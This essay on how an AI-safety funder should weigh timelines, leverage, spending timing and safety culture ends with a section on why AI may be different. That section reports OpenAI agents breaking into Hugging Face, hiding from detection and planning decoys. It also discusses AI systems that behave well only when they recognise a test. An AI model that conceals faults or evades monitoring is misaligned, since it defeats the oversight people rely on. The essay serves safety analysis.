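Even a rough leverage estimate can reverse a decision. In *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026), Trevor Levin, a programme officer for AI governance and policy at Coefficient Giving, considers whether someone who wants to influence AI policy should spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree. He supposes that the degree makes a person 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036 and has no effect after that. For someone who treats the end of 2033 as a deadline, five years of work with the degree would achieve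 exactly as much as seven years without it.

Levin proposes replacing the deadline with a distribution over when people will make the most important decisions about AI, some of which will come after AI has become transformative. He takes his figures from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, multiplies each period's share by an estimate of leverage, and rescales the products to total 100%. He calls the result "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

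| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Product | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

In a simple calculation, the adjustment makes skipping the degree better than taking it. Before the adjustment, someone who skips the degree can influence 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points' worth of decisions, while someone who takes it misses the first period but gets 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. After the adjustment, skipping the degree gives 87 and taking it gives about 60.

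Levin adapted the leverage figures from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal Coefficient Giving survey from 2024, and says they may be "totally wrong". Levin's conclusion in this example doesn't require them to be accurate, because skipping the degree is the better choice if leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times leverage in the following years.

His reasons for that advantage are that, if AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem and today's observers probably know which companies, techniques and political leaders will matter. Cotton-Barratt's formula already includes the first reason as total effort and the second as relevance, so a funder who used the formula and then multiplied by three would count the same advantage twice. A single multiplier is also too crude for comparing different kinds of work. Levin notes that a master's degree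 remains useful if AI comes late, whereas researchers preparing for a late scenario have to guess what the technology will look like.

In Robert Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord accepts that work aimed at short timelines is more neglected and more concrete, but he thinks backing only projects that pay off within a year or two goes too far. The risk that AI arrives first might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even a half, but Ord thinks this hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as a quicker one. Such projects must be uncommon, though. In *Broad Timelines*, he guessed that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines.

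### Whether other people's responses cancel the gain

A grant adds less than its face value if it replaces work that someone else would have funded. AI companies have commercial reasons to stop their models from deceiving customers or deleting files, so they may pay for some safety research on current systems anyway. If a funder pays instead, the company can spend the savings on making its models more capable. But a grant that trains people can attract further money, as in the growth model. finm's calculation counts only the change in total effort after both effects, which is what a funder should try to estimate.

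If the danger comes late, governments and other donors have many years to notice a gap and fill it, and MacAskill and Taylor expect them to deal with more of the takeover risk without help. If it comes before 2030, they have less time. Rival AI companies, however, can react within months in any scenario, and their reactions may do more damage than a donor's withdrawal.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Safety research that makes each advance less dangerous might therefore encourage the firms to go faster, which would undo some of the safety gain. Hidden capabilities also make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, which is a reason to fund ways of checking what rivals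 have built.

Subsidies can also backfire. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models an outsider who lowers the price of computing power for competing developers. The effect on safety depends on whether extra computing power improves safety or performance faster. In many versions of the model, the outsider gets better results by subsidising the less safety-conscious developer, because the more careful one will sacrifice less safety to keep up. A funder who always supported the most careful company could therefore be helping the one whose behaviour would change least.

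In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more in the short term and moved them ahead faster, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Participants took more risks when they were behind. A measure that slowed only one company might therefore make that company less careful once it had fallen behind. The experiment can't show how large this effect would be in the AI industry, where large organisations make the decisions and a catastrophe would also hurt people outside the race.

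These results are reasons to discount safety research that also makes AI products more useful, because it is the research companies are most likely to fund themselves and use to develop AI faster. They don't imply that safety work is futile.

### The funder's comparison

The funder can now assign each option a leverage in each scenario, which is the number of basis points of existential risk that $1 billion would remove if that scenario were real. The figures used here are invented.

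| Option | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Culture | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

Research does most good in the early scenario, when the dangerous systems resemble those it studied. Its figure of 3 basis points is an average that includes cases where the danger arises before the work is finished. If a third of the early scenario's probability falls before 2029, and the research achieves nothing in those cases, it has to reduce risk by an average of 4.5 basis points in the rest. The culture option has little effect before 2030, except through a few habits that form and people who are trained sooner than expected. The present-harms option isn't in the table because its main benefits aren't reductions in existential risk.

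At the funder's probabilities of 30%, 35% and 35%, the expected reductions are

research: 0.30 × 3 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 1.36

culture: 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.35 × 2 = 1.55.

Culture is worth slightly more than research. Suppose the early scenario has probability p and the other two are equally likely. Research is then worth 3p + 0.65(1 − p) and culture 0.5p + 2(1 − p). Research overtakes culture when p exceeds about 35%, only five percentage points above the funder's estimate.

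The two forecasters from the previous step disagree by far more than that.

| Probabilities used (early/middle/late) | Research | Culture |
|---|---|---|
| Fast forecaster (80/10/10) | 2.53 | 0.80 |
| Slow forecaster (5/15/80) | 0.54 | 1.93 |
| Funder (30/35/35) | 1.36 | 1.55 |
| Equal mixture (42.5/12.5/45) | 1.54 | 1.36 |
| Geometric pool (33/20/47) | 1.33 | 1.50 |

Research is worth about three times as much as culture if the fast forecaster is right, and less than a third as much if the slow one is. The funder kept the equal mixture as a check on decisions made at 30/35/35, and here it reverses the ranking. The geometric pool uses the same two forecasts but restores the original ranking, so the choice of how to combine forecasts is enough to change which option comes first.

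The leverage figures are at least as fragile. The funder can weight each reduction in risk by the value of the future it protects, using MacAskill and Taylor's figures for 2027, 2035 and 2045 to represent the three scenarios. The threshold for research then falls from 35% to about 33% on Taylor's published figures and rises to about 39% on MacAskill's. Displaced funding could change the threshold more. If 30% of the research money went to work that companies would have funded anyway, and none of the culture money did, research would overtake culture only when the early scenario's probability reached about 49%.

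The figure of 2 for culture in the late scenario needs the most scrutiny, because that scenario includes the possibility that the danger never arises. If there is a 50% chance of that within the late scenario, culture must remove 4 basis points in the other half to average 2. To achieve this, an organisation would have to keep its good habits through decades of staff turnover and changing technology. At 30/35/35, culture loses its lead if its average in the late scenario falls below about 1.4.

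## Choosing what to start now and what to leave until later

The comparison of research with culture assumed that the funder spends the whole $1 billion in January 2027, but the funder could hold some back. Some work would do more good if it began in 2032, when people will know more about the systems they have to make safe. Other work will be useless unless it begins years before anyone needs it.

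### Five effects of timing

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) describes one effect that favours delay and four that favour an early start. Ord calls the effect that favours delay nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or what would help. He imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then find that another risk mattered more, that regulation would have worked better, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. If she had waited, she would have known more about where to direct her effort.

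Course setting, meaning work that changes what people do later, is a reason to start early. If a movement is training the wrong specialists, for example, the sooner it discovers and corrects the mistake, the more years it has to benefit. Self-improvement is another reason, because it brings lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as those from a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation.

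Growth comes from work that increases the labour available later. Ord thought that an early hour spent recruiting people to a cause could well produce a hundred hours of later work, although a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse. Serial depth matters when a task has stages that can't overlap. For example, builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. Extra people can't shorten such a task much, so it has to start early. Ord was least sure of this effect, because the business examples he knew of needed a head start of a couple of years at most.

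Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much if done early. He therefore recommended emphasising this general work for a decade, then shifting towards research on specific risks. These guesses assumed there was plenty of time. In a survey of experts, the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. Ord inferred that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. His decade ended in 2024, so even on the original schedule the emphasis should now be moving towards specific research.

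### What survives a shorter horizon

Efforts to grow the field lose the most value in the funder's early scenario, which leaves less than three years. In their note for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor put the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, at 10–25% a year. At 25%, a community roughly doubles in three years, but grows ninefold in ten years and about 265-fold in twenty-five. An hour spent on growth could plausibly lead to a hundred hours of work over Ord's horizon, but not before 2030.

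Whether self-improvement is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to recover the time spent on it. If training takes T years and raises a person's output by a fraction g, recovering that time takes a further T ÷ g years of work. A one-year course that makes someone 25% more productive breaks even five years after it starts, which is too late for the early scenario but soon enough for most of the middle one. A two-week course with the same benefit breaks even ten weeks after it starts.

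Course setting is still valuable if it is quick. A month spent choosing better grants uses up about 3% of the three years, so it is worthwhile if it makes the money more than about 3% more effective. Nobody can finish a project with a serial depth of five one-year stages before 2030, so a funder preparing for the early scenario should drop it, while one preparing for the mid-2030s should start it at once. Nearsightedness is a minor problem in the early scenario, but it is as serious as ever for a danger that arises in 2045.

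### A project that takes five years

Ord's five-year book project had a one-in-five chance of being too late, which reduced its expected value by only 20%. In his essay for Forethought, he suggests that people working on AI undervalue slow projects such as founding a research field, finishing a PhD or rising through a government department. When he first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years before the essay, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners. But Ord chose this example knowing that it had succeeded, and someone who tried to found a field that nobody joined would give a less encouraging account.

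The 80% also depends on Ord's timeline. If the danger is equally likely to arise in each year of the 2030s, the funder's probabilities give a 30% + 7% = 37% chance that it arises before January 2032. A five-year project that starts in January 2027 would then keep 63% of its value. It would keep 18% on the fast forecaster's probabilities and 92% on the slow forecaster's.

Even an accurate percentage isn't enough to choose between projects, because it leaves out leverage. Suppose a five-year project is worth 100 if it finishes in time, and a quick one is worth 60. With a one-in-five chance of being too late, the slow project wins by 80 to 60. But if the quick project would do three times as much good in the case where the danger comes within five years, its expected value is

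0.2 × 180 + 0.8 × 60 = 84,

so it wins even though the slow project is no more likely to be late. Ord accepts the general point, and thinks the neglect of AI safety today sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

### The case for waiting

People who wait will have better information. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that safety research becomes more relevant as the first superintelligent system gets closer, because researchers can be more confident that they are studying the right techniques. Some work can't start early. *“Endgame safety” for AGI* gives the example of research that needs an AGI's source code, which nobody will have until they are close to building one.

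AI may also greatly reduce the human effort that safety research takes. In an interview published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Cotra says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely more on AI for safety work as it improves. If AI will do a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, human work on it now adds almost nothing. A 50% chance of this cuts the expected value of that human work by about half, and a 90% chance cuts it by about nine-tenths. A project that was three times as good as the next best is still worth choosing after losing half its value, but usually not after losing nine-tenths.

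This estimate assumes that human work matters equally whether or not the AI help comes. A world without that help is probably more dangerous. Work done now might matter more there, or it might be too little to make a difference.

AI help with safety may also come too late or go to other uses. Cotra told Wiblin in October 2025 that there might be a year or less between AI automating AI research and superintelligence that nobody can control. Companies would have to move a lot of AI labour from improving AI to making it safe, just when competition was fiercest. None had promised a particular share. Cotra was still fairly optimistic about using each generation of AI to manage the risks of the next, but wanted people to start work with long lead times beforehand.

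*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* gives another reason to start early. If people have already begun a line of research, they can tell a later AI system to continue it. Otherwise, they have to rely more on the system's own judgment about what to study. The essay applies this argument to theory that people alone might need decades to make practical, such as work on how rational agents make decisions.

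One commenter on the essay agreed that half a paper was better than none, but guessed that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful. The commenter added that giving AI systems a wrong theory could entrench bad ideas. Another thought that a company's AI researchers would pursue only what its leaders respected, so human researchers should build their own credibility with those leaders. Others disagreed about whether outside researchers would be able to use the best models.

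The argument from direction is a good reason to state a problem clearly and work out how to recognise a solution. It is a much weaker reason for people to spend years on the later steps, which AI could do faster if its work can be trusted. A commenter pointed out that research on ageing depends on observing slow processes, and the same is true of research on how workers' lives change after AI replaces their jobs. This data has to be collected as the changes happen, because AI can analyse the records later but can't go back and collect them. It makes more sense to delay projects that are mostly programming, because AI is likely to make programming cheaper.

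### Keeping choices open

Option value is what people gain by being able to decide later, when they know more. For example, suppose the funder gives the fast and slow forecasters equal weight and has to put all the money into one option. Research is then worth 1.54 basis points and culture 1.36. If the funder could learn today which forecaster was right, the best choice would be research in one case and culture in the other, with an expected value of

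0.5 × 2.53 + 0.5 × 1.93 = 2.23.

The information would therefore be worth 0.69 basis points.

But if the information took a year to arrive, research could not begin until January 2028 and would finish in January 2030, too late for the early scenario. Even if the fast forecaster turned out to be right, research would then be worth only 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.13. Waiting would have removed the one option that the information might have supported, so the funder would choose culture whatever the answer was. The funder could then expect at most 1.36, which is less than the 1.54 from starting research immediately.

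Governments face a similar problem with new technology. When a technology is young, they can control it easily but don't yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, businesses and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. Open-weight AI models are an extreme case, because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. A developer can fix or withhold a model before release, but nobody can recall it afterwards, even if evidence of misuse appears.

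The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a related "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Mistaken rules, like the technologies in the Collingridge dilemma, can become hard to change.

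Bengio and colleagues note that some rules use the computing power used to train a model to decide which precautions its developer must take. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count. A legislature that waited would have avoided this mistake but would have had no rule while the models improved.

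The dilemma is less severe for measures that produce evidence and are easy to change. A government that requires reports of serious incidents, for example, can learn from them whether stricter rules are necessary. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures that generate evidence, including incident reporting, safety evaluations and protection for whistleblowers, but these are too new for anyone to know how well they work. Governments can also give a rule an expiry date. Or they can state in advance what finding would trigger a stricter measure, as companies do in some of their safety commitments.

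### Models of spending now or later

Money that a funder doesn't spend can earn a return, but it is no use for prevention if the danger arises first. If r is the yearly return and h the chance that the danger arises during the year, a dollar held back for a year is worth

(1 + r) × (1 − h)

as much as a dollar spent now, assuming that spending works at once and that grants stay equally good. A 30% chance of danger over three years is about 11% a year. At a return of 5%, waiting a year then reduces the value of the money by about 7%. On the slow forecaster's figures, waiting increases it by about 3%.

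This rule ignores the fact that a funder who spends everything at once will run out of good grants. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a fuller model. A single funder controls all the money that the effective altruism community has set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder can buy research, buy influence over AI developers, or save. Research and influence together make up "preparedness", and the chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. The funder chooses a spending schedule to maximise the total, over all years, of

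chance that AGI arrives that year × chance of success given preparedness × discount for other catastrophes.

Cook and Corlouer assumed that savings would grow by 20% a year at first and 8.5% eventually. In their model, research lost about 3% of its value a year as it became outdated, and influence lost half its value in just under three years. Doubling a year's research spending increased that year's progress by only 23%.

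They concluded that the community should spend at least 5% of its capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. It was spending at most 3% at the time. The highest rate applied when the median date for AGI was 2030 and safety was hard. With a median of 2040 and medium difficulty, the best rate averaged about 12% a year until 2030. The gain from following the best schedule instead of spending a constant 4% a year ranged from less than 2% to 39%.

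These results are now mainly of historical interest. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes estimating some of them. It doesn't handle research funded by other people well, which the authors considered its biggest weakness. They estimated the community's wealth at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the month after they published. The model assumes smooth growth, so it doesn't account for the risk of losing half the money in a week, which is a reason to spend sooner.

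In a different model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate is also higher on short timelines, but it never exceeds 5% a year. The model's author says it isn't correct. The two models' results for short timelines range from 5% to 35%, so a funder can't take a spending rate from either. They still give the $1 billion funder some guidance, because spending everything in the first year isn't the best choice in either model.

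### A test for each project

Four questions can help a funder decide whether to start a project now. The most urgent is how long the project will take to do any good. The latest useful start date is the date when people will need the results minus this lead time. For example, if inspectors need five years of training and must be ready by 2033, their training has to start by 2028. Safety culture also takes a long time to build. The funder should do this calculation for each scenario.

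The funder should also ask what would be hard to undo if they start now and if they wait. Cancelling a training programme wastes some money, but nobody can make up for years of missing records. It also helps to check whether the project would be useful in more than one scenario. Training is more widely useful than research on one model's quirks because trained people can move to a new problem. Finally, the funder should ask whether somebody else, including an AI system, will do the work later and still be in time. Anyone who expects governments to do it should be able to say which government, with what staff and by when.

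The table applies these questions to some hypothetical projects.

| Project | Lead time | Hard to undo | Useful in | Will others do it later? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train inspectors | about five years | little | middle, late | perhaps, but slowly | start now |
| Test 2027 models for deception | months | little | mainly early | companies, in part | start now |
| Record how AI changes jobs | many years | a missed year of data | all three | nobody can recover lost years | start now |
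| Write a large software tool | months, and falling | little | all three | AI probably will | wait, unless the early scenario needs it |
| Make a future AI design safe | unknown | little | late | probably | state the problem, then wait |
| Set a legal limit on computing power | years | the limit, once in law | uncertain | governments, perhaps too late | draft now, with an expiry date |

When the answers conflict, it often helps to split the project. A ministry can hire staff, draft a bill and require companies to report incidents now, and set the exact limit after it has read the reports. If the danger comes early, the ministry will at least have people who understand the problem and a bill ready to pass.

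## Deciding whether to build a safety culture before the danger is certain

Building a safety culture takes longer to produce results than the funder's other options, and its benefits are harder to measure. If the funder waits until the danger is certain, it may be too late to change how AI companies work, but the money may have bought little more than training courses if the danger never comes. Nuclear operators, airlines, hospitals and NASA have worked on safety culture for decades, and their results are the best available guide to what the money might buy.

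### From Chernobyl to aircraft carriers

Chernobyl's fourth reactor exploded in April 1986, during a test that its operators ran with several safety systems switched off. The IAEA's advisory group first put most of the blame on the operators, but changed its mind in its 1992 report, INSAG-7. Under some conditions, lowering the control rods to shut the reactor down briefly raised its power instead. Engineers at Ignalina, another Soviet plant, had seen this happen in 1983. The designers knew about the flaw but hadn't corrected it by 1986, and Chernobyl's operators didn't know how dangerous it could be. The group concluded that the designers and regulators had also lacked a safety culture, so retraining the operators would not have been enough.

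The group's 1991 report, *Safety Culture*, had already set out separate requirements for policymakers, managers and individual staff. The IAEA (1998) described it as a basis for judging whether a safety culture was effective. In the foreword to a later IAEA report (2002), Director General Mohamed ElBaradei wrote that winning the workforce's commitment was as important as engineered safeguards and formal management systems.

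Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) described American aircraft carriers, where young crews land jets on a moving deck and many sailors leave every year. The crews stayed safe by training constantly, and even junior sailors could call off a landing. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Weick and Sutcliffe identified five habits in such organisations: people worry about small failures, distrust simple explanations, watch what happens on the front line, prepare to recover from mistakes, and let whoever knows most make the decision, whatever their rank.

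This research can't prove that the habits prevent accidents, because the researchers chose organisations that already had good records and didn't compare them with similar ones that had bad records. Two critics also doubted that good habits are enough. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable in complex systems where trouble spreads quickly. Although the American nuclear arsenal had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, Scott Sagan reported a long series of close calls in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found that the people involved often had reasons to play them down.

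### How the main practices work

Reporting without blame means people can report mistakes, including their own, without being punished. American aviation adopted it after an airliner hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots didn't want to confess to the regulator that could suspend their licences. NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over the scheme in 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA waives penalties for most unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

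Authority to stop work lets a junior employee halt a test or a launch without first persuading a manager. Suppose that halting a test costs $100,000 and the accident it might prevent would cost $100 million. Halting is worthwhile whenever the chance of an accident is above one in a thousand. At that level of risk, an employee will raise, on average, 999 false alarms for every accident they prevent, so if the company punishes false alarms, employees will soon stop raising any alarms.

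Independent review gives the decision to people who don't lose money or status if a project is late. It helps even when everyone is honest, because a team that has spent a year on a project finds it hard to see what it has overlooked.

Near misses matter because serious accidents are too rare to learn from. If an organisation has 100 near misses for every accident, and staff report a fifth of them, managers get 20 warnings per accident. These warnings help only if the near misses have the same causes as accidents and somebody acts on the reports. At Ignalina, the engineers noticed the problem and the designers heard about it, but the reactors stayed the same.

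### What other industries achieved

Hospitals provide the best data, because many of them can try the same programme. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily et al., 2010) compared 74 American veterans' hospitals that had trained their surgical teams with 34 that had not yet. The training taught surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists to brief one another before operations, challenge one another, and discuss afterwards what had gone wrong. Yearly surgical deaths fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others. The hospitals weren't assigned at random, so those that trained first may have been improving faster anyway.

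The evidence for a better-known success is less certain. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) followed 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. The units introduced five hygiene steps for inserting tubes into large veins and a programme to improve safety culture, and nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step. Within 18 months, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of tube use. But the study had no comparison group. When England copied the programme, *'Matching Michigan'* (Bion et al., 2013) found that infections also fell sharply, but no faster after staff were trained than before. Some of Michigan's improvement might therefore have happened without the programme.

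American nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants, and chief executives see how their plants compare. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explains that rivals cooperated because they feared another accident at any plant would turn the public against all of them. Automatic emergency shutdowns at a typical American reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. The government also tightened its rules in those years, so INPO doesn't deserve all the credit. Peer review missed some serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

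In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) surveyed employees at 63 nuclear sites and found that sites with better safety culture scores tended to have better safety performance in the same year. The evidence linking those scores to later performance was weaker. Good performance may also lead employees to rate their culture more highly, so the survey can't show which caused which.

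Aviation has the longest record of voluntary reporting, with more than two million reports since 1976. An alliance of American airlines, manufacturers and regulators calculated that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Analysts used incident data to decide what to fix, but cockpits also got better warning equipment in that period, and nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

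The evidence is good enough to justify cheap practices such as briefings and protected reporting, but too weak to support a precise estimate of what spending $1 billion on safety culture would achieve, particularly in an industry that has never spent that much on it.

### How NASA's safety culture decayed

In the 1950s, a Redstone missile went out of control during a test, and an engineer admitted that he might have caused a short circuit while tightening a connection. Wernher von Braun, who ran the programme, sent him a bottle of champagne. Weick told the story in *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (1987) as an example of how leaders encourage people to report mistakes. Von Braun's team later became NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster rockets that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986.

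Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the boosters on several earlier flights. The shuttle returned safely each time, so engineers and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA's managers at Marshall challenged the advice, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. In effect, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when the managers should have had to prove that it was safe. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Two shuttles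 were eventually lost in 135 flights, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

NASA created a new safety office after the Challenger accident. Seventeen years later, a piece of foam struck Columbia's wing during launch, and a history of harmless foam strikes again reassured managers. Engineers asked three times for images of the damage, but managers did not obtain any, and the shuttle broke up on its return. The *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. The safety staff relied on funding from the programme they were supposed to check, and that programme had been under pressure from budget cuts and a tight schedule.

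Upkeep matters to a funder who hopes to help in the late scenario. If a safety culture loses 10% of its effect each year without upkeep, one completed in 2032 will keep only about a quarter by 2045. The culture option's figure for the late scenario is therefore plausible only if someone keeps paying for upkeep.

### The case for starting early

A small organisation is easier to shape than a large one. Suppose an AI company with 1,000 employees grows by 50% a year. After five years it has about 7,600, and even if nobody has left, the original staff make up only 13%. Newcomers learn what is normal from the people already there, so habits formed in the first year can spread as the company grows. Bad habits spread too, and a company that waits five years will have to change the minds of 7,600 people, some of whom were promoted for shipping products quickly.

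People also take habits with them when they change jobs. An engineer who learns at 25 to report a strange test result may run a laboratory at 45. But aircraft carrier crews and NASA's history both suggest that habits last only while an organisation keeps practising and rewarding them.

A safety culture can also repay its cost if existential danger never comes. In an invented example, a company expects to lose $200 million a year to leaks, outages and lawsuits, and would recover the cost of a $20 million safety programme by preventing a tenth of those losses. But if the programme saves money, the company has good reason to pay for it without a donor's help. The company is less likely to pay to prevent harms that would never appear in its accounts, such as harm to outsiders who will never sue or a catastrophe that destroys the company along with everyone else. A donor adds most by funding what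 companies leave out, such as independent evaluators, legal help for employees who report dangers, and a body that collects incident reports from rival companies.

### Why AI may be different

Most safety habits developed around machines that don't try to hide their faults. If a valve fails at random, 300 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that it fails less than about 1% of the time. But 300 clean tests of an AI system that behaves well only when it recognises a test reveal almost nothing about how it will behave elsewhere. Near misses are no longer reliable warnings either, because the system may conceal them. Airlines also learned much of what they know about safety from crashes, whereas nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards.

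OpenAI's agents gave an early example of concealment when they broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. According to a letter to the company from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), the agents showed concern about being caught, coordinated to avoid detection, and planned to "sacrifice" some of their number as decoys. OpenAI at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, as it explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. Fixing the security hole would not have addressed that cause.

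But the human part of the failure was familiar. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had emailed executives months earlier, worried that the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, no extra security measures followed. Nobody knows whether better monitoring would have stopped the agents, but an organisation that took such warnings seriously would have had a better chance of stopping them. Old safety habits can help people act on what technical work on deception finds, but they can't replace that work.

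Competition is a harder problem, because a company that stops for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors did. Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that this voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement. Nuclear operators had competitors too, but they believed that another company's accident could put them out of business. A serious accident may convince AI companies of the same, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

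Safety practices can also become a formality. In a trial in eight hospitals around the world, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% once staff began using a checklist. Ontario later told its hospitals to use surgical checklists, and the hospitals reported almost always using them. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared death rates at 101 hospitals before and after they adopted checklists. The rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. One likely explanation is that many teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was meant to start.

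The policy researcher David Manheim has argued that AI companies lack several conditions that helped other industries build safety cultures. People in AI disagree about the main risks. Unlike pilots, who may die in a crash they cause, AI developers are more likely to hurt strangers with their mistakes, perhaps years later. Safety cultures also rely heavily on routines such as checklists and drills, which suit everyday dangers better than rare or future ones. Airlines and nuclear operators know that a safety problem can halt their operations, whereas AI companies put profits first. AI took its norms from universities, where few researchers think about the risks of their work, and from start-ups that prize speed. Manheim adds that managers who want to change this culture will struggle if they keep hiring people who don't care about safety.

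Manheim still thinks safety culture is worth pursuing. He suggests that companies make a routine of looking for future risks, attacking their own systems to find weaknesses, and auditing. He warns that audits become a formality where people don't care about safety, but thinks they could at least make it widely known which companies are unsafe.

His argument is strongest on who suffers from a mistake. It explains less well why some industries became safe, since nuclear operators gained several of these conditions only after Three Mile Island. The conditions also don't guarantee success. NASA's staff agreed that losing a shuttle would be a disaster, knew the astronauts personally, and had many routines, yet their safety culture decayed.

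### What AI companies did in 2025 and 2026

AI companies score poorly in independent safety ratings, although these ratings measure documents better than behaviour. Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and three companies failed. No company scored above D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute campaigns to reduce such risks, but its graders also judged conduct that matters even to people who doubt those risks. For example, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and the reviewers thought OpenAI had not always treated staff in line with its policy. The institute admits that its method may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure.

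Safety culture is also hard to judge from published safety plans alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated 12 companies this way, and eight scored 10% or less on risk culture. Elon Musk's company xAI scored 50%, partly for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. The institute's reviewers later gave xAI an F for governance and found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

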